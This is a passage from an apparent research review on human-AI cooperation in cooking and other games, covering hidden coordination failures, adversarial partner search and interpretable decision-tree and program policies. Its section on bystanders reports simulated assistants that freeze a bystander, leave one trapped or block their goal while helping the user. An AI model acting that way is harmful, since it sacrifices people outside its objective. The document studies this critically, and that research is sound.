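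The 80% figure describes one illustrated game, so it isn't a failure rate. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent's training may not have included the person's strategy, which is plausible given the gaps that *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* found in cloned players' behaviour. Games with real people demonstrate the general concern well, but none of these studies tested it in a setting where a frozen partner could have consequences outside the game.

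### Failures that the score hides

A developer who sees a score of 0 at least knows that something went wrong. Paleja and colleagues also designed a kitchen, Optional Collaboration, in which a mediocre strategy can earn a respectable score. Soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more there than soups with a single ingredient. The researchers programmed two simple strategies. The team scores 306 when each cook works alone on single-ingredient soups, and 408 when the cooks take the extra time to pass ingredients across the central counter. A network trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 295 with a simulated partner from its training, and people who played with it in the paper's 50-participant experiment could not score much above 306. A developer who saw only the 295 would not know that 408 was possible.

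Paleja and colleagues suspect the problem comes from the training pool. About a third of its partners are untrained and act at random, so the agent may learn to do everything itself. If so, the problem has no easy fix, because Fictitious Co-Play does much worse without partners that haven't finished training.

To detect this kind of failure, one has to measure something other than the score. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action in STRIPS, an old notation for planning problems, which lists the facts that must hold before the action and the facts that it makes true or false. An action by player $j$ at time $t$ and a later action by player $i$ are interdependent if

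$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k})$$

Here $\text{add}$ is the set of facts that the first action makes true, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts that the second action needs. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact. The exchange counts as constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. This rules out two cooks passing the same onion back and forth.

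Biswas and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and three later methods that also train against a pool of partners, known as COLE, MEP and HSP. They used two kitchens: Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where they can choose to. The agents played with copies of themselves, with cloned humans, with a scripted partner and with people. The final study had 31 participants, all students, and the games with people gave these averages:

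| Method | Score, Counter Circuit | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored | Score, Forced Coordination | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

An "offer" is an action that the partner could follow up, such as putting an onion on the counter for the partner to take. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored most offers. Score correlated strongly with constructive exchanges in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a poor guide to cooperation wherever cooperation is optional.

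The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks, because the wall in that kitchen forces the score and the number of exchanges to rise together. At the usual 20 points per soup, the averages come to almost exactly four exchanges per soup, the number needed to pass three onions and a dish. The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is the more important finding. It is clearest in games between copies of the same agent, where COLE and HSP both scored 120 but COLE made 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP only 1.8.

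In that comparison, passing more onions earned COLE no extra points, so a low count is not always a fault. The measure also counts any onion left on the counter as an offer, whatever the person intended, and it misses help that involves no exchange of objects, such as a cook stepping aside. With a well-chosen test partner, the problem can also show up in the score. When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for its teammate, FCP and HSP accepted none of them and scored 0.

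In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward. The agents had more of these exchanges, and their task score stayed about the same. It is still unclear whether people would find these agents better partners. So far, the evidence that agents can score well while cooperating poorly comes from games, including games with people.

### Searching for failures with rational partners

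Waiting for people to stumble on an agent's weaknesses is slow, so developers would like to train a partner that looks for them. In a competitive game, they can train an adversary to make the agent under test, called the victim, score as low as possible, and the adversary succeeds by finding real weaknesses. In a cooperative cooking game, the adversary can lower the score just by not cooking. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in Cramped Room, where agents from two earlier methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. Any partner would score badly with such an agent, so the low score is not evidence of a weakness in the victim.

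A small game makes the problem clear. The victim chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. If the partner chooses E, the team loses a point whatever the victim does, so an ordinary adversary always picks E and the victim learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, by which they mean that its policy must be the best possible choice with at least one partner:

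$$\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} S(\pi_{\text{victim}}, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{\text{adv}} \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

$S$ is the team's expected score, and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that score highest with partner $\pi'$. E is not the best choice with any partner, so the rule excludes it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now plays D, which is the best choice with a partner who plays B. The victim can learn from this, because playing B more often would raise its score. If both keep training, the victim ends up choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

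It is hard to impose this rule directly on a neural network. Rational Policy Gradient does it with an additional agent called a manipulator:

1. The adversary trains to score well with the manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage the game.
2. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that whatever the adversary learns from it will work badly with the victim. To do this, it calculates how a change in its play would alter the adversary's next learning step, and how the altered adversary would then score with the victim.
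3. After training, the developers discard the manipulator and watch the adversary play with the victim.

The adversary also gets a little practice with the victim. Otherwise it might fail just because the victim's play was unfamiliar to it.

In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues used this method on a self-play agent that scored 240 with itself and found a partner with which it scored 4.6. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but this partner went counterclockwise, which is just as sensible. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility* found, however, that people liked MEP agents in one layout because the agents always went counterclockwise, which made them easy to adapt to. A fixed habit can therefore work well with a partner who is willing to adapt but fail with one who isn't.

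An auditor could use this kind of search on a black-box policy, but finding nothing would not prove the policy safe. In a game about collecting coins of matching colours, a self-play agent that scored 0.98 in training scored 0.96 under one version of the search and 0.16 under another. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the adversary's policy will always end up rational. The method looks for partners who play well in their own way, so it might miss failures that happen when a person makes a mistake or stands still.

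### Finding and repairing the cause

Rudin worried that people can't find the errors in black boxes. The studies above give this concern some indirect support. Carroll and colleagues built their agents and had full access to the weights, but described their explanation of the agents' behaviour as speculation. Paleja and colleagues could also only suggest why the Fictitious Co-Play agent tended to work alone.

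Researchers have found and fixed faults without reading any weights. Lauffer and colleagues identified the clockwise habit by watching games. They also trained agents with a version of their method that keeps searching for incompatible partners, and these agents played almost perfectly with every AI partner tested in Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues made their agents less stubborn by changing the pool of training partners. But retraining produces a new policy that may have new faults, so the developer has to test it again.

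Paleja and colleagues go further and argue that human-machine teams will not succeed in the real world, especially in healthcare and manufacturing, unless the machine's policy is readable. The failures described here do not establish this. One could test it by planting the same fault in a readable policy and in a network, then comparing how quickly people find and repair it in each. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that unreadable policies are harder to repair is reasonable but unproven.

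### Misplaced trust

People misplace their trust when they rely on a partner in situations it can't handle, or refuse to rely on it in situations it can. Over-reliance is the more obvious safety risk, and team scores could plausibly lead to it. Paleja and colleagues found that people generally rated higher-scoring agents more favourably. Biswas and colleagues point out that a person may make up for an idle partner, so that the team's score hides the partner's weakness. Someone could then trust an agent because of a score they had largely earned themselves.

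So far this argument combines two separate findings. None of these studies was designed to test it by letting people come to rely on an agent and then putting them in a situation where it fails. Some evidence points the other way, since people who played Hanabi with learned partners rated them low. Ratings also do not simply follow the score. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the human-aware one, but they clearly preferred the human-aware one.

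### Harm to bystanders

In all of these games, everyone affected by the AI shares its reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that even then, their method does not guarantee that the policy will respect its partner's preferences or welfare. A bystander would have even less protection, because the reward does not account for them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own goal squares, and boxes can block their way. One kind of assistant infers where the user is going and helps them get there. The other maximises the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next:

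$$E_i(s) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Person $i$'s empowerment is the mutual information between their next $H$ actions and the state those actions lead to, starting from state $s$. The experiments used $H = 3$. Empowerment is high if different actions lead to different states, and zero if the person ends up in the same state whatever they do. Much of its appeal is that an assistant can maximise it without knowing what the person wants.

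Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment, added up over the game, than they would with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and found disempowerment in these shares of them:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
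| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on that goal for the rest of the game. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not help the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may be why it gave less reason to freeze them.

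The percentages count any loss of empowerment, however small, so they don't show how serious the harm was. The baseline is also odd, because a random assistant that can freeze people would presumably do so sometimes. The simulated people follow fixed plans, so they can't object or work around the assistant.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. So far, the only evidence of this kind of harm comes from simulations without real people.

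### Which concerns a readable policy would address

A readable policy would help most with finding and repairing faults. If a cook's policy has no rule for taking an onion from the counter, an inspector could notice this before anyone plays with the cook, and would see that it can't cooperate by passing onions, however good its score is.

A readable policy can still fail with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, an ordinary program that calculates a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, takes the first step, and plans again after seeing what its partner did. Although its method was fully explicit, it too scored far worse with a simulated human than with itself. The researchers could identify a likely reason, because the planner expected its partner to move optimally and people move much more slowly. A second planner, which predicted its partner using a model that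 imitated human play, often got stuck in loops. The researchers traced this to their decision to make all the agents choose actions without randomness, which kept the calculation manageable.

Reading the policy might show people where it will fail, or it might make them trust it more without helping them predict what it will do. Only experiments in which people see the policy can settle this.

Whether reading a policy would reveal harm to bystanders depends on the kind of harm. A rule such as "if the bystander moves near the user, freeze them" would alarm anyone who read it. But the assistant that left someone trapped in a corner might have no rule about the bystander, so the inspector would have to notice what was missing. Someone would also still have to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up for the bystander's sake, because reading the policy can't settle that.

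## Simulation studies of policies in the form of decision trees

People can find some faults in a readable policy by inspecting it before anyone plays with it, but this helps little if the policy plays badly. Researchers have tested this trade-off in simulation, mostly by measuring how well decision trees score and how large they have to be.

A decision tree policy is a set of nested yes/no questions about the current situation, such as whether a soup is ready. Each internal node contains one question, and the answer determines which of two branches to follow. The leaf at the end of the path gives the action. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path, so a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves.

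*SPOT* (2025) calls optimising a decision-tree policy notoriously difficult. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that raises the score. A tiny adjustment to a threshold in a tree usually changes no actions, so the score stays the same and doesn't show which direction would improve it. Researchers avoid this problem either by training a network first and fitting a tree to its behaviour, or by training a tree with smooth versions of yes/no questions.

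### Copying a trained network

Fitting a tree to situations and actions recorded from a network's games is the obvious way to copy the network, but the tree's mistakes will lead to situations that the network never reached, for which the tree has no examples. An older method called DAGGER addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached.

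Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on the situations that matter. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Play some games with the current policy and record every state. In the first round this policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Ask the network for its action in each recorded state, and add the answers to a growing collection.
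3. Give each state a weight according to how much a wrong action there could cost.
4. Draw a training set in which states with large weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it. The fitting algorithm, CART, builds the tree from the top and picks the question at each node that best separates the actions.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a state $s$ is

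$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the score the network expects from $s$ onwards, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the score it expects if it takes action $a$ first and then plays as usual. Suppose a cook is crossing an empty kitchen early in the game, and the worst possible move would cost the team 1 point on average. Later the cook is holding a soup next to the serving area with one step left, and any action except serving costs 20 points. The second state gets 20 times the weight of the first, so the tree will use its limited number of questions to get that one right.

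Bastani and colleagues show that fidelity, or how often a policy agrees with the network it imitates, can favor a policy that earns much less reward. In their example, a corridor has a reward near each end, and the network walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the larger one. A policy that always goes left has high fidelity because it agrees with the network in all but one of the states the network visits, but it misses the turn and scores nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, so its fidelity is low, yet it collects a reward nearly as large as the network's.

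VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAGGER's. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 and DAGGER needed 3,459. A tree with one question and two leaves could balance a pole on a moving cart. But the tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than its network (4,014 against 4,189).

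*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. Copying a network also depends on whether a tree can express the network's behavior. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the network poorly also plays poorly. The network may have found a strategy that takes thousands of questions to describe, even though a slightly different strategy would need only ten.

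A decision tree trained to copy a network can either explain the network or replace it. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only explains them, the tree is a surrogate, and Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations applies. If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, and its disagreements with the network matter only if they make it perform worse. In most of the multi-agent studies below, the tree is meant to replace the network.

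### Copying a team of networks

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to several agents in two ways. The simpler version, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent. While it trains one agent's tree, networks control all the other agents. The weight of a state depends on how much a wrong action by the agent being trained would reduce its expected return if the others acted as their networks do.

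Training a decision tree with network partners suits a team in which only one agent needs a readable policy. But if trees replace all the networks, each tree has to work with partners it wasn't trained with. These partners are small trees that make mistakes the networks didn't make.

MAVIPER, the second version, trains the trees together. It makes three changes:

- All the trees play together when the program collects new states, so each tree sees the situations that the other trees' mistakes lead to.
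- The weight of a state no longer assumes that the other agents act perfectly. For agent $i$ it is

$$\tilde{\ell}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i^{*}(x,\pi_i^{*}(x),a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^{*}(x,a_i,a_{-i})\right]$$

  where $x$ is what all the agents observe, $\pi_i^{*}$ is agent $i$'s network, and the average is over the possible actions $a_{-i}$ of its teammates.
- The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, the program predicts what each finished tree would do in each recorded situation. It drops situations that too few of the trees would handle correctly, because one agent's correct action may be worth little when the others get theirs wrong.

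Milani and colleagues compared decision trees produced by MAVIPER and IVIPER in a game called physical deception. Two defenders try to cover two targets at once, while an adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which one it is. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of games against a range of adversaries, and IVIPER's in 33%. Trees fitted to recorded games succeeded in 24%, and the original networks in about 89%.

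The trees also gave a clue to the cause. The researchers measured which features each tree relied on and found that MAVIPER's two defenders mostly attended to different targets, while both of IVIPER's mostly attended to the real one. This left the other target uncovered and made the real one easier for the adversary to identify. This is a modest example of an analysis that is harder to do with neural networks, though the researchers used a summary of the trees and didn't have to read every branch.

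The methods differed less when a single tree joined a team of networks than when every agent had a tree. One MAVIPER tree with a depth of up to 6 kept its team above 75% of the networks' performance in all three games tested, and IVIPER nearly matched this. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. When the researchers scored physical deception by reward instead of success, a single defender fitted to recorded games did best at depth 6, because the reward also depends on how well the adversary plays.

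MAVIPER is slow because it keeps fitting extra trees to predict how the unfinished ones will turn out. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, introduced HYDRAVIPER, which gets the trees to coordinate by choosing their training data differently. It gives each state one weight for the whole team:

$$p(o) \propto \bar{Q}^{*}(o,a^{*}) - \min_{a}\bar{Q}^{*}(o,a)$$

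Here $o$ is what the agents observe, $a$ is a combination of actions by all teammates, $a^{*}$ is the combination the networks would choose, and $\bar{Q}^{*}$ is the teammates' average expected score. Suppose either of two cooks could deliver a soup before time runs out, and both networks would send their cooks for it. IVIPER changes one cook's action at a time, which doesn't lower the expected score because the other cook still delivers the soup. HYDRAVIPER changes both actions, which loses the soup, so it gives the state a large weight. All the trees then learn from the same sample of important states, and the program can fit each tree separately.

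HYDRAVIPER saves time in two other ways. It discards states where the agents' joint choice of actions makes little difference, and plays only enough new games to replace them. This leaves more of a fixed budget for later rounds, when the trees play better. It also chooses among the trees from all rounds by testing each set in a few games, then using most of the remaining games to test the promising sets.

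Chen and colleagues compared the three methods in physical deception, in a game where three agents must cover three targets without colliding, and in simulations of traffic lights in two German cities. All trees had a depth of at most 4. The table gives average scores, with running times in brackets.

| Task | Network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three targets, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
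| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 min) | 7.7 (196 min) | 7.7 (20 min) |
| Cologne, three junctions, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
| Ingolstadt, seven junctions, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,265 min) | 24.3 (978 min) | 19.8 (188 min) |

The times don't include training the network, which every version of VIPER needs first and which can take longer than the rest. In the single-agent experiments of *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER could take 8 hours, mostly to train the network, while a method that trained the tree directly usually took at most 2.

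In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees clearly performed better than the networks they were trained to imitate. This may be partly because the method keeps the best trees from 100 rounds based on how well they control traffic, not how closely they imitate the networks. Some of their differences from the networks could then be improvements. In the game with three targets, every tree method performed much worse than the network.

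The preprint of *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) also reports that trees fitted only to the networks' own games had queue lengths of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt, several times those of any method in the table. These trees lacked both the extra practice and the weighting, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Chen and colleagues knew of no interpretable multi-agent method for a team of more than seven agents. HYDRAVIPER has to compare every combination of the teammates' actions, and in Ingolstadt there are 1,944. Dividing the junctions into two groups reduced the largest set to 72 combinations and cut the running time by up to 47%, with similar queue lengths.

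### Training a tree directly

Paleja and colleagues, whose Optional Collaboration kitchen appeared earlier, wanted a tree that could learn to cook by trial and error with no network to copy. Their Interpretable Discrete Control Tree starts from an older design in which every question has a soft answer. Node $i$ calculates

$$y_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha(w_i^{\top}x - b_i)\right)}$$

where $x$ is the list of features that describe the situation, $w_i$ gives each feature a weight, $b_i$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answer changes around that threshold. The result lies between 0 and 1 and gives the probability of a "yes". In the older design the policy follows both branches at once, in these proportions, and blends the actions at the leaves. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in behaviour, so the tree can train like any other network. But it is about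 as hard to read as one, since every node mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every action.

Training a soft tree first and converting its answers to yes or no afterwards can severely reduce its performance. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022), a soft tree that balanced a pole perfectly scored 1,000, but its hardened version scored 5. In a lane-keeping task, the score fell from 465 to −43,526. Each node loses a little information when it hardens, and a tree that was never trained in its hard form has not been adjusted to compensate.

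Their solution is to harden the tree at every step of training. When the tree picks an action, each node uses only its most heavily weighted feature and answers yes or no. To adjust the weights, the training program uses the slopes of the smooth functions, as if the nodes were soft. The score therefore comes from the hard tree, while the slopes still give a direction for improving it. In the same two tasks, trees trained this way with a fixed output at each leaf scored 984 and 374.

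For the cooking game, each leaf holds probabilities for macro-actions, such as fetching an onion or putting an ingredient on the counter. Paleja and colleagues penalise leaves that spread their probability over many actions, so that the finished leaves list only a few. They also tried leaves with a single fixed action, which would be easier to predict, but these trees didn't learn to play as well. Someone who reads the tree may therefore know only that the AI will probably fetch an onion.

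### From a soft node to a readable rule

A hypothetical AI cook uses three features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether a soup is ready ($x_1$), whether the partner is holding an onion ($x_2$) and whether the AI is holding a dish ($x_3$). One node gives these features weights of 2, 0.4 and −0.3, with $b = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$. If a soup is ready, the partner is holding an onion and the AI is not holding a dish, the node calculates 2 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.83.

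Hardening the node keeps only the feature whose weight is furthest from zero, here $x_1$. The node's condition becomes $2x_1 - 0.8 > 0$, or $x_1 > 0.4$. If the weight were negative, dividing by it would reverse the inequality. Since $x_1$ can only be 0 or 1, the node now tests whether a soup is ready. The dropped features could never have changed the result in this node, but in other nodes they might.

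Suppose that training produces this tree, with one action per leaf to keep it short:

```
soup ready > 0.4?
    yes: soup ready > 0.3?
             yes: fetch a dish
             no:  fetch an onion
    no:  partner holding an onion > 1.2?
             yes: wait
             no:  fetch an onion
```

It has four leaves, but the AI can reach only two of them. Contextual pruning, the method Paleja and colleagues use to find such cases, works down from the top and keeps track of the range each feature can still have. Every feature starts between 0 and 1. On the first "yes" branch, "soup ready" must be above 0.4, so asking whether it is above 0.3 is redundant. On the "no" branch, the program finds a threshold of 1.2, which no feature can exceed, so the answer is always no and the AI never waits. Removing both questions leaves:

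```
soup ready?
    yes: fetch a dish
    no:  fetch an onion
```

The short tree behaves exactly like the long one in every state, so it loses no fidelity. It also shows more clearly that this cook ignores its partner.

### Scores in the two kitchens

Paleja and colleagues gave their trees 13 yes/no features, covering what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and what is on the counters. A separate path planner carried out the macro-actions. Each tree had 256 leaves during training, but pruning reduced the tree for Forced Coordination to two leaves and the one for Optional Collaboration to three. When the researchers tried sizes from 8 to 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, the larger trees learned to score higher, even though most of their branches were unnecessary.

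The researchers then compared the trees with networks trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Each policy played 50 simulated games with partners from its own training:

| Kitchen | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

These scores use a different scale from the standard game. In Forced Coordination, each soup earns 60 points, and the cooks get a few more for useful steps in making it. If each soup takes three onions, it earns a total of 77 points, so the tree's team served about four soups a game and the network's team about five.

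The gap doesn't measure how much a team loses by using a tree, because the two kinds of policy also trained differently. The tree learned with a single partner that was also learning, while the network learned with a pool of 96 saved partners, from beginners to experts. It is hard to tell which policy this difference favoured. The tree could specialise in working with its one partner, which should help when it is tested with that partner. But two beginners who learn together can easily settle on a poor strategy, and the network had some skilled partners to learn from.

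The tree scored poorly in Optional Collaboration. Both hand-programmed strategies described earlier scored higher than either trained policy, so explicit rules can do well in this kitchen, although those rules may need information or memory that a small tree over these 13 features doesn't have. The training method seems at least as likely as the tree form to have caused the poor score.

*Cognition to Control* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, using humanoid robots that help to carry objects. In a task with three carriers, a tree succeeded 70.3% of the time and a network trained by the same method succeeded 74.7%. But each question in this tree combines all the inputs in a weighted sum, and each leaf contains a formula that calculates the robot's movements. One can see which path the tree took, but explaining why would be much harder than with the cooking trees. The gap may be smaller partly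 because this tree is less readable.

It is also unclear whether Paleja and colleagues would have got a better tree by copying a neural network. Chen and colleagues say that methods for training trees directly suffer from instability and lower performance. But across the driving paper's six single-agent tasks, directly trained trees with fixed outputs beat trees copied with DAGGER in three and lost in three, with similar numbers of leaves. For the cooking game, the study didn't test a tree copied from the Fictitious Co-Play network, which would have been a useful comparison because both policies would have drawn on the same training partners.

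### How large a readable tree can be

Most of these researchers limit the depth of their trees because they assume that small trees are readable. Milani and colleagues limited depth to 6, which allows 64 leaves, and Chen and colleagues limited it to 4. Neither group asked people to read the trees, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a user study to find out whether the trees help people understand the policy. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes the relationship between depth, sparsity and interpretability as unclear. Anyone inspecting a team's policies also has to read several trees together. Trees for seven junctions, with 16 leaves each, could have 112 leaves in total, and the length of the queue at one junction depends on what happens at neighbouring junctions.

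Larger trees can lose much of the benefit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are no longer simulatable. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. The paper reports that 18% of the questions in the trees concern the distance to the nearest target and calls such figures an audit trail. An auditor can learn from them which information a tree often uses, but not what the policy will do. Software can still check trees of this size, so they may be useful for formal proofs even if nobody can read them.

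Deeper trees don't always score higher. In all four of Chen and colleagues' tasks, trees of depth 4 did better than trees of depth 2, 3 or 5. They suspect they had too little data to coordinate the deeper trees. If so, the best depth depends on how many games are simulated, and larger trees, which are harder to read, might do better with more data.

Good features can keep a tree small, but someone has to design them. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the pixels on the screen. In the cooking game, the path planner handles all the walking, which is a large part of what a standard Overcooked-AI policy has to learn. This is sensible, but a two-leaf tree then describes only part of the AI's behaviour. If the AI blocks a corridor, the cause may be in the planner, and someone who reads only the tree won't find it.

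The features also limit what information about its partner a tree can use. The trees described here choose each action from the current observation and have no memory. The Pong tree could take recent movement into account only because its features included velocity and acceleration. A cooking tree whose only input about its partner is what the partner is holding can't learn that this partner always goes clockwise, unless a designer adds a feature for it. In Hanabi, the meaning of a hint depends on earlier moves, so the designer would have to decide in advance which parts of the history matter.

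### Unvisited states and unfamiliar partners

A decision tree gives an answer for every possible state, including states unlike any in its training data. The usual fidelity test doesn't measure how good those answers are. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* used 100,000 recorded decisions for training and measured agreement with the network on another 20,000. If both sets come from the same kind of play, high agreement is little evidence that the tree's answers are good in states that such play never reaches.

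VIPER collects the states that the tree itself visits, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games, but a formal check found a starting position from which it could miss the ball. The network it copied did not fail from that position.

With a human partner, the person's actions would also lead to new states. In the earlier example from *OvercookedV2*, agents stopped cooking when someone put plates on several counters. VIPER would collect such states only if a training partner behaved that way, and would then label them with the actions of a network that might also fail there, so the tree could learn the same mistakes. An inspector could still look up what the tree does when the counters are full, provided that the features record this.

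The multi-agent tree studies provide little evidence about partners like this, because they mostly pair agents with agents. Milani and colleagues varied their trees' opponents, but the teammates were always trees from the same training run or the networks that the trees had copied. MAVIPER improves coordination by fitting the trees to one another. This suits traffic lights under common control, but for a partner that has to work with strangers, it could have the same drawback as self-play. Nobody measured cross-play scores, so it is unknown how well a MAVIPER defender would work with one from a separate run.

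A few studies also tested their trees with people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) did so in Overcooked-AI, and Paleja and colleagues had people play with their small trees and, in one condition, edit them. The simulated scores of 315 and 171 cannot predict how those games went, because a person who can see that the AI follows two rules may play differently from the AI's training partner.

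## Simulation studies of policies written as programs

Decision trees are hard to train, and most of the trees in the previous section had no memory and little information about the partner. Some researchers have instead searched directly for short programs or asked language models to write them. Such a program can record what the partner just did and use it to guess what comes next. In simulated kitchens, these programs often score as well as trained networks or better. But two of the published programs contain faults that their developers do not mention and that anyone can find by reading closely.

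### Searching for a list of rules

*KnowPC* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small language for cooking policies and a method that searches for good policies written in it. Each policy is a list of if-then rules. The language has 13 conditions, such as whether the cook is holding an onion or can reach a pot that needs onions, and 9 actions, such as going to the nearest onion dispenser and using it. A rule can combine several conditions and negate any of them. A separate path-finding program moves the cook. None of the conditions mentions the partner, because Gu and colleagues expect the partner's behaviour to show in the state of the pots and counters.

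Even this small language allows far too many programs to try. A list of 8 rules, with up to 4 of 12 conditions in each and 8 possible actions, can take about $(8 \times 9968)^8 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{39}$ forms. When the researchers searched without any guidance, the resulting programs scored 0 in all five standard layouts. KnowPC therefore works out how the kitchen operates before it searches:

1. An extractor compares each moment of recorded play with the next and notes what changed. To decide whether the cook caused a change, it looks at the actions the cook took whenever that change occurred. If the cook nearly always took the same action, the cook probably caused it. If the actions varied, the cause was probably the partner or the cooking timer. The extractor measures this variety by the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the share of cases in which the cook took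 action $a$, and keeps only changes with an entropy of at most 0.1.
2. A reasoner links these changes into a graph and derives the conditions under which each action makes sense. Taking an onion from the dispenser works only with empty hands. Looking one step further, the onion is useful only if some pot needs it, so the reasoner adds that condition too.
3. A synthesizer starts with 200 random programs that respect these conditions. Over 50 rounds it swaps pieces between programs and keeps those that score highest in self-play.

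The look-ahead in the second step matters most in Forced Coordination, where removing it cut the average self-play score from 223.6 to 61.2. Finally, KnowPC collects the programs with the best trade-offs between score and length, and picks the one that plays best with the whole collection. This collection resembles a very small version of the varied partner pool in Fictitious Co-Play.

The search took about six minutes per layout. The networks took between half an hour and 36 hours, but those times come from the original papers, so they were probably measured on different machines. Gu and colleagues paired KnowPC's programs with agents from six network methods. Averaged over the five layouts, the programs had the highest scores with unfamiliar partners, and every network scored higher with KnowPC than with an agent from any other network method. With cloned humans, KnowPC scored clearly higher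 than the networks in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination but slightly lower than the best network in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The researchers suggest that those two kitchens require more attention to the partner. This is plausible because KnowPC's language has no conditions about the partner.

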